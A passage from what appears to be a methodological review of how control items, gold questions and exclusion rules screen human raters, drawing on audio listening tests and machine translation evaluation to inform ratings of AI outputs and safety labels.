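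There are reasons to think they are similar. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that preference scores under-represent factual errors, and that an assertive tone distorts how people judge errors. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) often skimmed or looked for keywords, and had trouble spotting contradictions in fluent answers. A planted error should therefore sit in an answer as fluent and confident as the reference. The Friday version of the message meets that requirement, unlike a garbled paragraph.

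Superficial cues can also spoil an item. In *MedPhysBench* (2026), a set of medical physics calculations, many of the planted errors left out a factor, which also shortened the worksheet. Flagging unusually short worksheets would detect 38% of the planted errors, and up to 79% in one category, with few false alarms. Organisers can avoid this by making some damaged answers longer than the reference and others shorter.

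### Control items for safety labels

For safety labels, the written policy replaces the user's request. The organiser needs outputs that are clearly harmless, outputs that are clearly harmful, and outputs near the boundary whose status follows from the policy. Harmless items that contain alarming words, such as an answer about killing weeds, are more useful because they expose raters who react to vocabulary.

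Two cases from the red-teaming guideline by Wan and colleagues would make good boundary items: the hacking steps that would fail, which still count as a successful attack, and the absurd fake news story, which doesn't. A rater who gets both wrong may be attentive but unfamiliar with the policy, and could improve with training.

The mix of control items also matters. Suppose 18 of 20 items are harmless and two are harmful, roughly the mix in red-team data when most attacks fail. A rater who clicks "safe" every time fails only 10% of the items and would pass a 15% limit. The organiser should either use similar numbers of harmful and harmless items or count failures separately for each group.

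A single output can also be a good control item for one question and a bad one for another. In the TikTok study, raters judged whether each comment referred to immigrants and whether it portrayed them negatively. On one comment, all six raters said yes to the first question but split four to two on the second. An organiser could use that comment to check the first judgment but would have trouble defending any answer to the second as the correct one.

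### When the reference is not the best answer

A streaming system is supposed to reproduce a recording, so by definition no version can be better than the original. Even so, a listener may give the top score to a near-identical copy and mark the original down, as AudioLabs Erlangen's *Audio Content and Subjective Evaluation* points out. A chatbot's answer has no original to reproduce, so a rater can prefer it to the reference without making a mistake. For example, a model might write the dentist a warmer message than the reference, or leave out the son's illness because the receptionist doesn't need to know about it.

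Tests of synthetic speech show how ITU's exclusion rule works in this situation. For *Rethinking MUSHRA* (2024), Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues collected 246,000 ratings of Hindi and Tamil speech, with a human recording as the hidden reference. In a separate blind comparison, Tamil listeners slightly preferred one synthetic voice to the human one, by 0.24 points on a scale from −3 to +3. In the main test, the human recordings averaged 84 in Hindi and 85 in Tamil. Since ITU's pass mark for the reference is 90, its rule would presumably exclude many raters who simply disliked something in the recording.

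The raters also seem to have rewarded resemblance to the labelled recording. When Varadhan and colleagues stopped telling listeners which sample was the human reference, the Tamil recording's score fell from 85 to 79 and the best synthetic voice's score rose from 71 to 77. This is a good reason not to show raters of text a labelled reference answer. The standard anchor, a degraded human recording, also failed. In Hindi, it averaged 71 and beat all three synthetic voices, probably because it kept the speaker's natural rhythm.

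Human-written text is also no longer a reliable ceiling for AI outputs. Kim and colleagues examined the human reference translations in WMT, an annual machine translation competition. These ranked first in five of the six language pairs examined from 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three from 2024. Depending on the language pair, between 19% and 87% of the reference segments contained at least one marked error. In *References Matter* (2025), three graduate students typically scored language models' summaries above human-written ones. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports a similar preference for AI text over expert writers' work. In *GDPval* (2025), industry experts judged 47.6% of the best model's work on professional tasks to be at least as good as a human expert's. Models have improved considerably since then, so a human expert's answer is now an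 even less reliable ceiling.

An organiser can avoid much of the problem by never asking raters whether the reference beats a model's answer. In the dentist example, each anchor pair sets the reference against a damaged copy of itself. Kim and colleagues built their pairs in the same way, so any error in the reference appears on both sides, and the reference only has to be better than the copy. However, these pairs can't show whether a rater recognises an answer that is better than the reference, which developers increasingly need to know.

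Audio engineers have a related problem with sound systems that have no original to reproduce. ITU's *Method for the subjective quality assessment of audible differences of sound systems* (2019) has raters judge these systems against their own expectations. It checks the raters with repeat items, suggesting at least two, and recommends including a system of well-understood quality where possible. For text, that system could be an older model with known weaknesses.

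Someone has to write the gold answers for control items, and may get them wrong. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists a mistaken gold label as one possible cause of disagreement between a model's labels and people's. *SemStyle* (2018) had crowd workers judge image captions, and revised or removed a few gold questions that the workers consistently failed. It also added questions on which all three earlier raters had agreed. Requiring unanimity makes the gold answers more reliable, but it favours easy items and rewards people for thinking like the first three raters. Using a reward model to choose the questions would bring the model's own preferences into the gold answers.

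Asking raters to explain a failure may be of limited help. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people chose between AI answers, and the researchers secretly swapped some of the choices afterwards. The participants noticed only 9% of 200 swaps, and some justified the answer they had rejected. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that the rater had that reason when choosing.

### What 20 control items can show

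Suppose the organiser borrows ITU's limit and excludes anyone who fails more than 15% of the control items. With 20 items, a rater can fail three and stay, but is out after four. If the rater fails each item with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of exactly x failures in n items follows the binomial formula:

P(x) = n! / (x! (n − x)!) × p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x)

For a careful rater who errs on 5% of items, the probabilities of zero, one, two and three failures are 0.358, 0.377, 0.189 and 0.060. They add up to 0.984, so the organiser excludes this rater 1.6% of the time. A rater who flips a coin between the two answers has a probability of (1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140) / 2^20, or 0.13%, of failing three or fewer items, so the organiser excludes this rater 99.87% of the time.

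Someone in between is much harder to catch. A rater who reads 70% of the items properly and guesses on the rest will be wrong about 15% of the time, because half the guesses are right. This rater passes about 65% of the time, although nearly a third of their labels are coin flips. The table gives the results for other numbers of items, always with the 15% limit:

| Control items | Failures allowed | Careful rater excluded | Guesses on 30%, passes | Guesses on half, passes | Coin-flipper passes |
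|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 26.5% | 38% | 18% | 1.6% |
| 7 | 1 | 4.4% | 72% | 44% | 6.3% |
| 20 | 3 | 1.6% | 65% | 23% | 0.13% |
| 40 | 6 | 0.3% | 61% | 10% | below 0.001% |

With six items, one failure is 17%, which is over the limit, so a careful rater with a 5% error rate has to get every item right. The probability of that is 0.95^6, or 73.5%. Adding a seventh item makes one failure acceptable and cuts wrongful exclusions from 26.5% to 4.4%, but it also lets many more half-attentive raters through. With so few items, the number of failures the rule allows matters more than its exact percentage. The TikTok study's qualifying test required 80% on the trap questions, and one candidate who got two of three right was excluded. The same careful rater would fail at least one of three 14% of the time.

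Adding items doesn't reliably screen out a rater who guesses on 30% of them, because that rater's error rate is exactly at the limit. Even with 100 control items, they would pass 57% of the time. The organiser has to lower the limit, and extra items make it possible to do so without excluding a larger share of careful raters. With 20 items and one failure allowed, the organiser excludes 26% of careful raters, about the same as with six items and no failures allowed, but passes only 18% of the raters who guess on 30% of items, compared with 38%.

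ITU can use fewer items because a rater who moves the sliders at random will nearly always score the hidden reference too low, while a random choice between two texts is wrong only half the time. With ten text pairs and one failure allowed, a rater who chooses at random passes about once in 93 attempts.

These calculations also assume that the answer key is right. If the expected answer to one of the 20 items is wrong, the careful rater will usually be marked wrong on it, and the chance of exclusion rises from 1.6% to 6.4%. With two wrong answers it reaches 21%. The coin-flipper's chance of passing doesn't change, so mistakes in the key harm only careful raters. Difficult items have a similar effect. If careful raters err on 10% of them, the organiser excludes 13% of careful raters.

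The organiser could adapt ITU's exemption for the filtered double bass by dropping any item that more than a quarter of the panel fails. But the organiser should look at the item first, since it may contain a real error that is fluent enough to fool most of the panel. Failures may also cluster. If ten items depend on one clause of a safety policy, a rater who has misread that clause will fail all ten, and the organiser will learn little more than from a single item.

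Very easy items are good for detecting carelessness, and a few dozen are enough to remove people who answer mostly at random. A test of skill needs harder items that competent raters still get right nearly every time, and probably more of them. Organisers can't keep adding control items indefinitely, because they have to pay for answers that contain no information about the models. In *QAScore* (2022), where crowd workers judged computer-generated questions, nine of the 20 questions in each batch were controls.

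### How many control items are worth paying for

Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best number for a related purpose. Their raters estimate quantities such as prices, and each rater has a bias and a random error, much as in the ITU weighting model. The organiser measures each rater's bias on k control items and subtracts it from that rater's other answers. If each rater judges ℓ items in total, the expected squared error of the combined estimates is proportional to

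(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k)

A larger k improves the estimate of the bias, which reduces the numerator, but it also leaves fewer ordinary labels, which reduces the denominator. The error is lowest at k = √(ℓ + 1) − 1, slightly less than the square root of ℓ. By this formula, a rater who judges 100 items should get about nine control items, and one who judges 440 should get 20. If raters also differ in how consistent they are, the rater with 100 items should get about 15.

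The software can also estimate the biases from the ordinary items at the same time, by comparing raters with one another. This requires far fewer control items, and in a very large project the best number falls to one per rater. The organiser still needs that one control item to detect leniency that the whole panel shares. This method may perform poorly if the statistical model is wrong.

The square-root rule is a guide to correcting raters, but excluding them takes more evidence. With nine two-way items and the 15% limit, the organiser would exclude 7% of careful raters and keep 60% of those who guess on 30% of items. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that when a small set of control items is reused for everyone, workers come to recognise and flag them.

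### Why the cutoff has to come first

Any limit on failures is partly arbitrary, so an organiser who has already seen the results can choose the one that gives the most welcome answer. Imagine that five raters compare a new model with an old one:

| Failures on 20 control items | Share of comparisons won by the new model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 54% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 3 | 46% |
| 5 | 44% |

The average across all five is 50% for the new model, a draw. It is 51.5% if the organiser allows three failures, 53.3% if two, and 52% if only one. Each limit is reasonable, so the developer could easily defend a limit of two, but choosing the highest of the four results pushes the reported figure upwards even if the models are equally good.

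Statisticians call this freedom "researcher degrees of freedom", and *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (2024) describes how selective reporting turns it into false positives and exaggerated effects. If an organiser tried five cutoffs and the results were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level by luck would be 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. Most raters pass every cutoff, so the results are correlated and the actual chance is between 5% and 23%. Psychologists who study fear conditioning face the same problem. They often exclude participants who fail to learn, but they don't agree on who counts as a "non-learner", and *Navigating the garden of forking paths for data exclusions* shows that the definition chosen can affect the results considerably.

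A screening rule can favour one side even if the number is fixed in advance. *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis* (André, 2022) found that removing outliers separately within each group under comparison produces too many false positives. An organiser who screened raters separately for each model would risk the same error. Karch (2023) objects that even removing outliers without regard to the groups usually biases the estimates and makes their confidence intervals invalid. That criticism applies most directly to rules that delete unusual scores. Control items are safer because the organiser judges raters on separate material, but only if failing them is unrelated to which model the rater prefers.

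The hidden reference in the speech study breaks that condition. As Varadhan and colleagues raised the minimum score raters had to give the human recording to be kept, the recording's average rose and the synthetic voices' averages fell, though the ranking of the voices didn't change. Some of this is automatic, because the rule removes the people who liked the recording least. A developer who compared a chatbot with human experts and dropped every rater who marked down the experts' answers would make the experts look better in the same way. Pairing a reference with a damaged copy of itself reduces this risk, as long as the damage doesn't alter a feature on which the chatbot and the experts differ, such as length or tone.

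## Experiments that test screening in listening tests

Screening is easier to test in audio than in text because researchers can play the same clips to a crowd at home and to a panel in a quiet laboratory, then compare the scores. Much of this work follows ITU's P.808, *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* (2021), which replaced a 2018 edition. ITU describes its crowd methods as a complement to laboratory tests.

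### A P.808 session

In the basic version, raters hear short clips of speech one at a time and score each from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Naderi and Cutler (2020), in *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation*, released free software that runs the test on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs. A rater goes through these stages:

1. **Qualification.** The rater answers questions about their hearing and background, and identifies digits spoken over noise. This happens once.
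2. **Device and room checks.** The rater adjusts the volume, shows that both earphones work, and picks the better clip in each of four pairs, which is hard to do in a noisy room. A pass on the room check lasts 30 minutes.
3. **Training.** The rater scores sample clips that cover the full range of quality.
4. **Rating.** The rater scores about a dozen clips, with a gold question and a trap question among them. The gold clip is obviously excellent or obviously terrible. In the trap, a voice interrupts the clip and asks for a particular answer.

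The software then discards sessions in which the rater failed a check or gave nearly the same score to everything. P.808 calls for at least eight ratings per clip, so the organiser collects more crowd ratings for any clip that has fewer.

### How close the crowd comes to the laboratory

To validate the software, Naderi and Cutler had a crowd rate 200 clips that a laboratory panel had already scored. The clips covered 50 kinds of transmission damage, and each group gave 96 votes per kind. The crowd's averages had a correlation of 0.954 with the laboratory's and a typical error of 0.24 points.

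Crowd scores can correlate highly with laboratory scores and still differ from them by a large amount. In *Subjective Evaluation of Noise Suppression Algorithms in Crowdsourcing* (2020), the same researchers had raters score the speech, the background noise and the overall quality separately. The crowd's speech scores had a correlation of 0.925 with the laboratory's, but typically differed by 0.73 points. An error of that size might not matter to a developer who only ranks models, but it would matter to one who counts every harm score of 3 or above as a successful attack.

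These correlations are also based on averages of about 90 votes or more, over clips that range from clean to badly damaged. They are little help in judging how far to trust a single vote, which may be all a reward model gets for a pair of answers. They also don't show what the screening contributed, because neither comparison includes unscreened results.

### Which checks identify unreliable sessions

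Naderi and Cutler tested the checks more directly by running one experiment five times with different raters. They compared how well the scores repeated across the runs, separately for sessions that passed and failed each check. A value of 1 means the five runs agreed perfectly:

| Check | Sessions that passed | Sessions that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gold question | 0.705 | 0.063 |
| Room check | 0.685 | 0.451 |
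| Headset detection | 0.588 | 0.605 |
| All checks together | 0.719 | 0.286 |

The gold question separated the sessions best. Headset detection made no difference, probably because the software recognised a headset in only about 40% of sessions. Raters failed a trap question in only eight sessions across all five runs, too few to analyse. They had seen a trap question in training, and Naderi and Cutler cite earlier research in which the mere presence of traps encouraged people to work more carefully.

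The table exaggerates the benefit of screening. Fewer sessions failed than passed, so the failed sessions' averages would have been less stable even if the raters had been equally good. The software also approved 89% of sessions, so if the rejected 11% had scored everything one point too high, including them would have raised the overall average by only 0.11.

Naderi and Möller (2020), in *Application of Just-Noticeable Difference in Quality as Environment Suitability Test*, found that people who failed the room check tended to score noisy clips too high and quiet clips too low, presumably because noise in their own rooms masked the noise in the recordings. Adding more raters in noisy rooms would not cancel this error. In the strictest version of the check, sessions that passed had a typical error of 0.30 points relative to laboratory scores, compared with 0.48 for sessions that failed. But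 the researchers tried nine combinations of difficulty and pass mark, and one produced no difference, so the best result may be partly luck.

### Two identical clips

P.808 software can also collect comparisons, which are closer to preference labels. The rater hears an original and a processed version in random order, and scores the second against the first from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). In *Speech Quality Assessment in Crowdsourcing*, Naderi, Möller and Cutler (2021) used a gold question that played the original twice, so the correct answer was "about the same". In their first experiment, 726 of 1,044 sessions passed this question and the earphone and room checks.

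The researchers also noticed that some raters were reversing the comparison. Raters were supposed to judge clip B against clip A, but they could replay the clips in any order, and some rated whichever they had heard last. A pair with one damaged clip would have revealed this mistake, but an identical pair cannot, because "about the same" is still correct when reversed. Naderi and colleagues changed the layout so that the clips always played in sequence, and three further runs correlated with one another at about 0.94.

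Scores from those three runs correlated at only 0.17 with laboratory scores from the early 1990s for the same clips. The laboratory listeners had barely lowered their scores for background noise. Naderi and colleagues suspected that these listeners had used one ear in a noisy test room and expected little of a telephone call, and concluded that the old scores should no longer be treated as ground truth. An organiser who had chosen screening rules to match that laboratory might have excluded the raters who heard the noise.

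### Screening a crowd test of speech codecs

*Screening Matters* (Treffehn, Eichenseer and colleagues, 2026) examined which screens bring crowd scores closer to the laboratory's. The experiment tested speech codecs, software that compresses speech for transmission, including recent ones built on neural networks. In each trial, the rater heard the original and then the compressed copy, and scored how annoying the damage was, with 5 meaning the damage was inaudible. Pia, one of the four researchers, gives figures for what is evidently the same experiment in a keynote, *Design Choices and Effective Evaluation of Modern Speech and Audio Codecs* (2026).

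The laboratory panel had 29 listeners and the crowd had 34, or 33 according to one of Pia's charts. Without screening, the crowd's average scores were close together. The original scored below 4, and some processed clips scored higher.

Pia then applied three screens. The gold questions checked how raters scored the original or an anchor. The rating-span rule removed raters who scored the original and the lowest anchor too close together. The anchor-ordering rule removed raters who misordered three copies with different amounts of added noise. A rater who gave each copy a random score from 1 to 5 would order them correctly, without ties, only 8% of the time.

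| | Crowd raters | Average error | Correlation with laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 33 or 34 | 0.573 | 0.929 |
| After screening | 14 | 0.230 | 0.974 |

Screening reduced the average error by 60% but removed nearly 60% of the raters. Pia estimates that a crowd test with about three times as many listeners would still be cheaper than the laboratory test and just as effective.

Some of the improvement is automatic, because the unscreened scores were too close together and keeping only people who use a wide range spreads them out. Stretching the crowd's scores mathematically would also have helped, without excluding anyone. But the screens must have done more than widen the scale, because screening raised the correlation with the laboratory scores, and stretching every average by the same factor would have left it unchanged. The share of variation in the laboratory scores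 that the crowd scores did not account for fell from 14% to 5%.

It is less clear which screens helped. Treffehn and colleagues list anchor ordering, rating span, traps and gold questions as effective. Pia leaves traps out of his final combination, and in his slides he calls standard screening "ineffective" without giving separate figures for each screen. Treffehn and colleagues also based their recommended set on this experiment's results, so it needs testing on new raters and codecs. The rating-span rule is the most questionable of the four because a listener who hears the damage clearly but finds it only mildly annoying could fail it.

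### The same screens in different crowds

Screening excludes far fewer listeners from laboratory panels of professionals. For *ODAQ* (2024), a dataset of audio quality ratings, researchers applied ITU's hidden-reference rule to 28 listeners and excluded two. The remaining 26 averaged almost 13 years of professional experience with audio.

In *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies*, Lechler, Moradi and Balic (2025) adapted the exclusion rules to suit non-expert listeners. A listener failed a trial by scoring the anchor above the hidden reference, or by giving identical scores to everything except the anchor. Listeners who failed more than 20% of trials were excluded. Unlike under the ITU's rule, scoring the hidden reference at 80 did not by itself count against a listener.

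The researchers ran the test on two marketplaces, Prolific and MTurk, and both crowds ranked the codecs in the same order as in-house experts. Prolific's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.95, and MTurk's at about 0.90. When the researchers repeated the test months later, MTurk's scores correlated with its earlier ones at 0.99. A repeat test alone would have shown that MTurk's scores were reliable, but not that they agreed less with the experts' scores than Prolific's did.

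The choice of control item also mattered. Lechler and colleagues piloted a low-pass filtered anchor, but participants found it harder to judge quality because the codecs caused a different kind of damage. The researchers replaced it with the output of an old-style codec at a very low data rate, which supports ITU's advice that anchors should resemble the systems under test. *Multi-dimensional Speech Quality Assessment in Crowdsourcing* (2023), where raters scored several qualities of each clip, found that the best gold questions were clearly bad in one respect and clearly good in another. A rater who gives every quality the same score will fail such a question. When raters score fluency and accuracy separately, the textual equivalent is the fluent message to the dentist that asks for the wrong day.

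Language affected the results even more than the marketplace did. In *P.808 Multilingual Speech Enhancement Testing*, Sach, Fu and colleagues (2025) translated the procedure for the URGENT 2025 Challenge, a competition for software that cleans up damaged recordings. The reliability checks accepted 82.3% of ratings in English, 62.8% in German, 41.1% in Chinese and 28.9% in Japanese. The researchers only asked raters whether they were fluent, and relied on instructions in the target language to keep out those who weren't. The rejected raters may have been careless, or may not have understood the instructions well enough.

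### Clear speech with the wrong words

A more serious failure also appeared among the URGENT ratings that passed screening. One system generated speech that sounded clean but often differed from what the speaker had said. Its Chinese output matched the original sequence of speech sounds slightly less well than the untreated noisy recordings did (0.56 against 0.59, where 1 is a perfect match). Yet raters gave that output 3.33 out of 5, the second-highest Chinese score among the 13 systems listed, and gave the untreated recordings 1.84.

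The gold questions could not have prevented this, because they tested whether raters could recognise very good and very bad sound. The raters also never heard the original, so they could not know that a plausible word was the wrong one. But some of the output was not real language, although Sach and colleagues describe it as sounding like English or whichever language was being tested. They recommend using native listeners and adding an automatic measure of whether the speech sounds are right. Their data cannot separate poor language skills from a natural tendency to judge sound when asked about quality.

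A draft test plan submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, favors testing generative systems with a reference because of the URGENT results. It also adopts the design of *MUSHRA-1S* (2025), in which raters judge one system at a time beside a fixed reference and anchor, so the other systems in the test cannot influence the score.

### Good speech that differs from the reference

In tests of synthetic speech, a labelled reference can cause the opposite problem by leading raters to score speech higher when it resembles that human recording. Varadhan and colleagues call this reference-matching bias.

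They redesigned the test in two ways. One version removed the label from the human recording. This narrowed the gap between the recording and the best synthetic voice in both Tamil and Hindi. In Hindi, it fell from 16.5 points to 7.6. Different people took the tests with and without the label, so differences between the panels may explain some of the change. The other version kept the label but gave raters a scoresheet, on which they counted mispronunciations, unnatural pauses, skipped words and other faults, and rated qualities such as liveliness and rhythm. A formula combined these into one score.

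The scoresheet reduced the standard deviation of the scores by 43% in Hindi and 53% in Tamil, but took nearly twice as long. It also showed how voices with similar totals differed. One Hindi voice, for example, had nearly twice as many sudden changes in loudness as another. A shared formula makes scores more alike whether or not its weights are right, so the smaller spread doesn't prove that raters judged better. Raters could adjust their entries if the total seemed wrong, but did so in only 1.3% of cases.

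The researchers then combined both changes and tested them on 30 native speakers of American English. In the standard test, the human recording scored 82.6 and the best synthetic voice scored 73.3. In the combined version, the scores were 79.6 and 78.5, and listeners in a separate blind comparison slightly preferred the synthetic voice. The ranking was the same in both versions of the main test, but a developer who saw only the standard scores would have thought the synthetic voice was clearly worse than a human.

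### From sound to meaning

The findings on carelessness probably carry over best to text ratings, because easy gold questions detect careless raters there as well as in listening tests. The room and earphone checks have no obvious equivalent in reading. Anchor ordering carries over only in part, because levels of added noise have a physical order, while raters may reasonably disagree about how to rank three flawed summaries.

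The URGENT raters' task was the closest to judging AI answers, because they had to notice when fluent output was wrong, and the screens did not ensure that they would. A reference might have helped them, but it can also hide errors. In the comparison experiment by Naderi and colleagues, one kind of clip had lost 20% of its audio packets, leaving gaps in the speech. It ranked last of 48 when laboratory listeners heard only the damaged clips, but 22nd when crowd raters also heard the originals. The researchers suspected that people who knew the sentence filled in the missing words without noticing. Raters who have just read a correct answer may similarly overlook what is missing from an incomplete one.

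## Experiments with degraded text in machine translation evaluation

Machine translation has the longest record of using deliberately bad text to check raters. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues planted damaged sentences among the translations they asked MTurk workers to judge in *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2013). The same four researchers later developed the idea into a complete method, Direct Assessment, which WMT, the annual translation competition, made its official method in 2017. The method's history helps with the problem the speech tests raised, that people who pass an easy check may still miss errors in fluent output.

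### How Direct Assessment checks its raters

Graham, Baldwin and colleagues describe the full procedure in *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?* A rater sees one translation at a time and moves a slider without numbers, and the software records its position as a score from 0 to 100. In some batches, raters judge adequacy, or how much of the original meaning the translation keeps. They see a human translation of the same sentence as a reference, so they don't need to know the original language. In other batches, raters judge fluency, or how natural the text sounds, and see only the translation.

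Each batch contains 100 items. Seventy are ordinary outputs of the systems under test, ten are damaged copies of some of those outputs, ten are exact repeats of others, and ten are human translations. At least 40 other items separate each damaged copy or repeat from its original, so raters are unlikely to remember their first score.

Software does the damage. Take the sentence "The minister said on Monday that the new bridge would open in June":

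| Kind of damage | Result |
|---|---|
| Deleting a run of words (adequacy batches) | The minister said on Monday would open in June. |
| Duplicating two words elsewhere (fluency batches) | The minister said bridge on Monday that the new bridge would open Monday in June. |
| Replacing words at random (a later variant) | The minister said on carpet that the new bridge would seven in June. |

The number of deleted words is four for a sentence of 9 to 15 words and a fifth of the total for a sentence longer than 20 words. In pilot tests, smaller deletions from long sentences had not lowered the scores enough.

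As with the anchors for the dentist's message, the organiser only has to be sure that the degraded copy is worse than the original. A rater does not have to agree with an expert either, because the test compares each rater's scores only with that rater's other scores.

The ten human translations work as hidden references. In adequacy batches they are identical to the reference on the screen, so anyone paying attention should score them near 100. Many workers failed this check, although Graham and colleagues had expected it to be too obvious to be useful.

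### The test on eight pairs

The significance test asks whether damage lowers a rater's scores by more than the scores normally vary. A real batch has ten damaged pairs and ten repeats, but four of each are enough to show how it works:

| Pair | First item | Second item | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output and damaged copy | 78 | 41 | 37 |
| Output and damaged copy | 64 | 52 | 12 |
| Output and damaged copy | 85 | 55 | 30 |
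| Output and damaged copy | 70 | 49 | 21 |
| Output and exact repeat | 72 | 69 | 3 |
| Output and exact repeat | 58 | 52 | 6 |
| Output and exact repeat | 81 | 66 | 15 |
| Output and exact repeat | 47 | 46 | 1 |

The organiser uses the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which starts by ranking the eight differences from smallest to largest. The damaged pairs take ranks 4, 6, 7 and 8, for a total of 25. If damage made no difference to this rater, every set of four ranks would be equally likely. Only two of the 70 possible sets total 25 or more, so the probability of such a result by chance is 2/70, or 2.9%. That is below the 5% limit, so the rater's scores are kept.

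If the rater had taken only 10 points off the last damaged copy instead of 21, the ranks would add up to 24. Four of the 70 combinations reach 24 or more, which gives a probability of 5.7%, and the organiser would discard all of this rater's work. That would happen even though the rater marked down every damaged copy, because eight pairs are too few for the test to confirm the pattern. Graham and colleagues call the test a high bar and did not use it to decide whom to pay, since people who fail it may have worked in good faith.

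Strict and generous raters can both pass, so the method also has to put their scores on a common scale. It does this by standardising them:

standardised score = (score − the rater's average) / the rater's standard deviation

If a strict rater averages 40 with a standard deviation of 10, a translation they score at 55 gets a standardised score of 1.5. If a generous rater averages 75 with a standard deviation of 20 and gives the same translation 85, its standardised score is 0.5. The strict rater therefore rated the translation higher relative to their usual scores. This comparison works only if the two raters have seen similar material, so every batch contains about the same number of outputs from each system.

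### What the filter changed

Graham and colleagues repeated WMT's 2012 evaluation of translation between Spanish and English with MTurk workers. The share of raters who passed the damage test ranged from 29% (94 of 319) for the adequacy of translations into English to 59% (22 of 37) for the fluency of translations into Spanish. The ranking of the systems broadly matched WMT's. The ratings cost about US$40 per system for each question and language direction.

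With equal numbers of judgments, the researchers also found statistically significant differences in 69.7% of the pairs of Spanish-to-English systems, compared with 19.7% under WMT's method. But WMT's raters had ranked five translations at a time, while the MTurk workers scored each translation separately on a slider. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from the new scale and how much from removing bad raters.

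The 2013 experiment compared filtered and unfiltered scores, though only for fluency. Only 13% of raters passed a stricter version of the test. When the researchers sorted the slider scores into five categories, the kappa between a rater's first and second scores for the same sentence rose from 0.50 to 0.65 after filtering. Some of that gain is automatic, because the same repeated sentences helped decide who passed. The kappa between different raters rose only from 0.12 to 0.13, and reached 0.17 when the researchers also standardised the scores.

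A similar filter barely changed the ranking of 11 systems. Six kept their rank and none moved more than two places. Graham and colleagues explain that people who click at random can't systematically favour any system, so their errors tend to cancel out. The gap between the best and worst systems widened from 25 points to 33, as one would expect, because random scores pull every average towards the middle. With fewer than 100 ratings per system, however, some of the widening may be noise.

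The filter therefore seems to have mattered less for ranking systems than one would expect from its high rejection rate. It matters more for single ratings, because there are no other ratings to average out a random click.

### Screened raters who put the human translation last

Ul Haq, Castilho and Graham (2025), in *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*, used the method on ten sets of German-to-English translations from WMT 2022, nine by machines and one by people. About 20% of each batch consisted of exact repeats and of copies with randomly replaced words. Of 225 raters who read the translations, 42 passed. A second group listened to a synthetic voice reading the translations, and 48 of 242 passed.

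Both groups ranked the human translation last. Among the readers, its average standardised score was −0.12, while the lowest machine score was 0.05. Each of the nine machine systems beat it by a statistically significant margin. If a filter were judged by the number of significant differences it produced, these nine would count in its favour.

The control items could not have prevented this. Anyone who reads a randomly damaged sentence such as "The minister said on carpet that the new bridge would seven in June" will mark it down. A real mistranslation is more likely to read "The minister said on Monday that the new bridge could open in June", which is fluent but presents a promise as a possibility. Random damage tests whether a rater is reading at all, and a rater who would miss "could" can still pass every item. Ul Haq and colleagues cite earlier work by Castilho and others in which crowd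 workers were worse than professional translators at detecting subtle errors.

A lack of skill alone should make good and bad translations score alike. It doesn't explain why the raters so clearly preferred the machines.

### Why the human translation might lose

Ul Haq and colleagues write at one point that scores should differ less between an original and its damaged copy than between repeats of the same item, which is backwards. The error is evidently only in the text, because a test run that way would have kept the wrong raters, and the raters they kept did give damaged copies lower scores.

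Chance may explain why the human translation came last rather than sixth, its rank by standardised score in WMT's official results. Those results used 2,100 ratings of it, compared with 371 from the readers who passed, and only one machine system scored significantly higher. When Ul Haq and colleagues ran the listening version again, the two sets of scores correlated only weakly. The exact rank is therefore unreliable, but the human translation didn't come first in the official results either.

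Ul Haq and colleagues favour a different explanation, that crowd raters prefer literal translations close to the reference. Suppose the German is "Das kannst du dir abschminken", an idiom telling someone to give up hope of something, and the reference is "You can forget about that". A machine translates the idiom as "You can forget that", and a second human translator writes "Not a chance". A rater who can't see the German has to judge both against the reference, and the machine's version contains nearly all the reference's words. Varadhan and colleagues found the same kind of bias when listeners judged synthetic voices beside a labelled human recording.

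The reference may also be wrong. If it omits a phrase, an accurate translation appears to have added something, and a careful rater will mark it down. Kim and colleagues found errors in many of WMT's references, so this must happen sometimes. In this case, more attentive raters would make the result worse, because they would notice more differences. The data from Ul Haq and colleagues can't separate this explanation from literalness. Separating them would require raters who know both languages and see the German.

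The crowdsourced ratings of computer-generated questions in *QAScore* offer a partial test. The researchers used nearly the same filter, with damaged copies that replaced part of the question with a string of words from another passage. About 35% of raters passed in the first run and 37% in the second. Raters saw the passage and the answer but no reference question, and they narrowly ranked the human-written questions first in both runs. This fits the idea that the displayed reference was the problem in the translation study. But the tasks differ, and the question-writing systems may have been weaker than the translation systems.

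It is also possible that the human translation really was worse, since human translations are not reliably good. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Graham, Haddow and Koehn, 2019) re-examined a well-known evaluation of Chinese-to-English translation that included two independent human translations. For sentences originally written in Chinese, one ranked first of nine and the other sixth, behind three machine systems.

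In the same data, the ranking depended on the choice of sentences. About half were originally written in English, so their Chinese "source" was itself a translation. On those sentences, the better human translation fell from first place to fifth. The three researchers recommended leaving such sentences out of future tests, so this problem may not have affected the 2022 data. Each half of the comparison also used only about 90 different sentences.

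The most likely explanation for the low score seems to be that the raters favoured literal translations, with flaws in the reference making the problem worse, but nobody has tested this on these raters. Whatever the cause, random word damage cannot detect it. An organiser who suspected a preference for literal translations could plant a free but accurate translation beside a literal one with a changed meaning, and check which the rater preferred.

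### Two tests that remove different people

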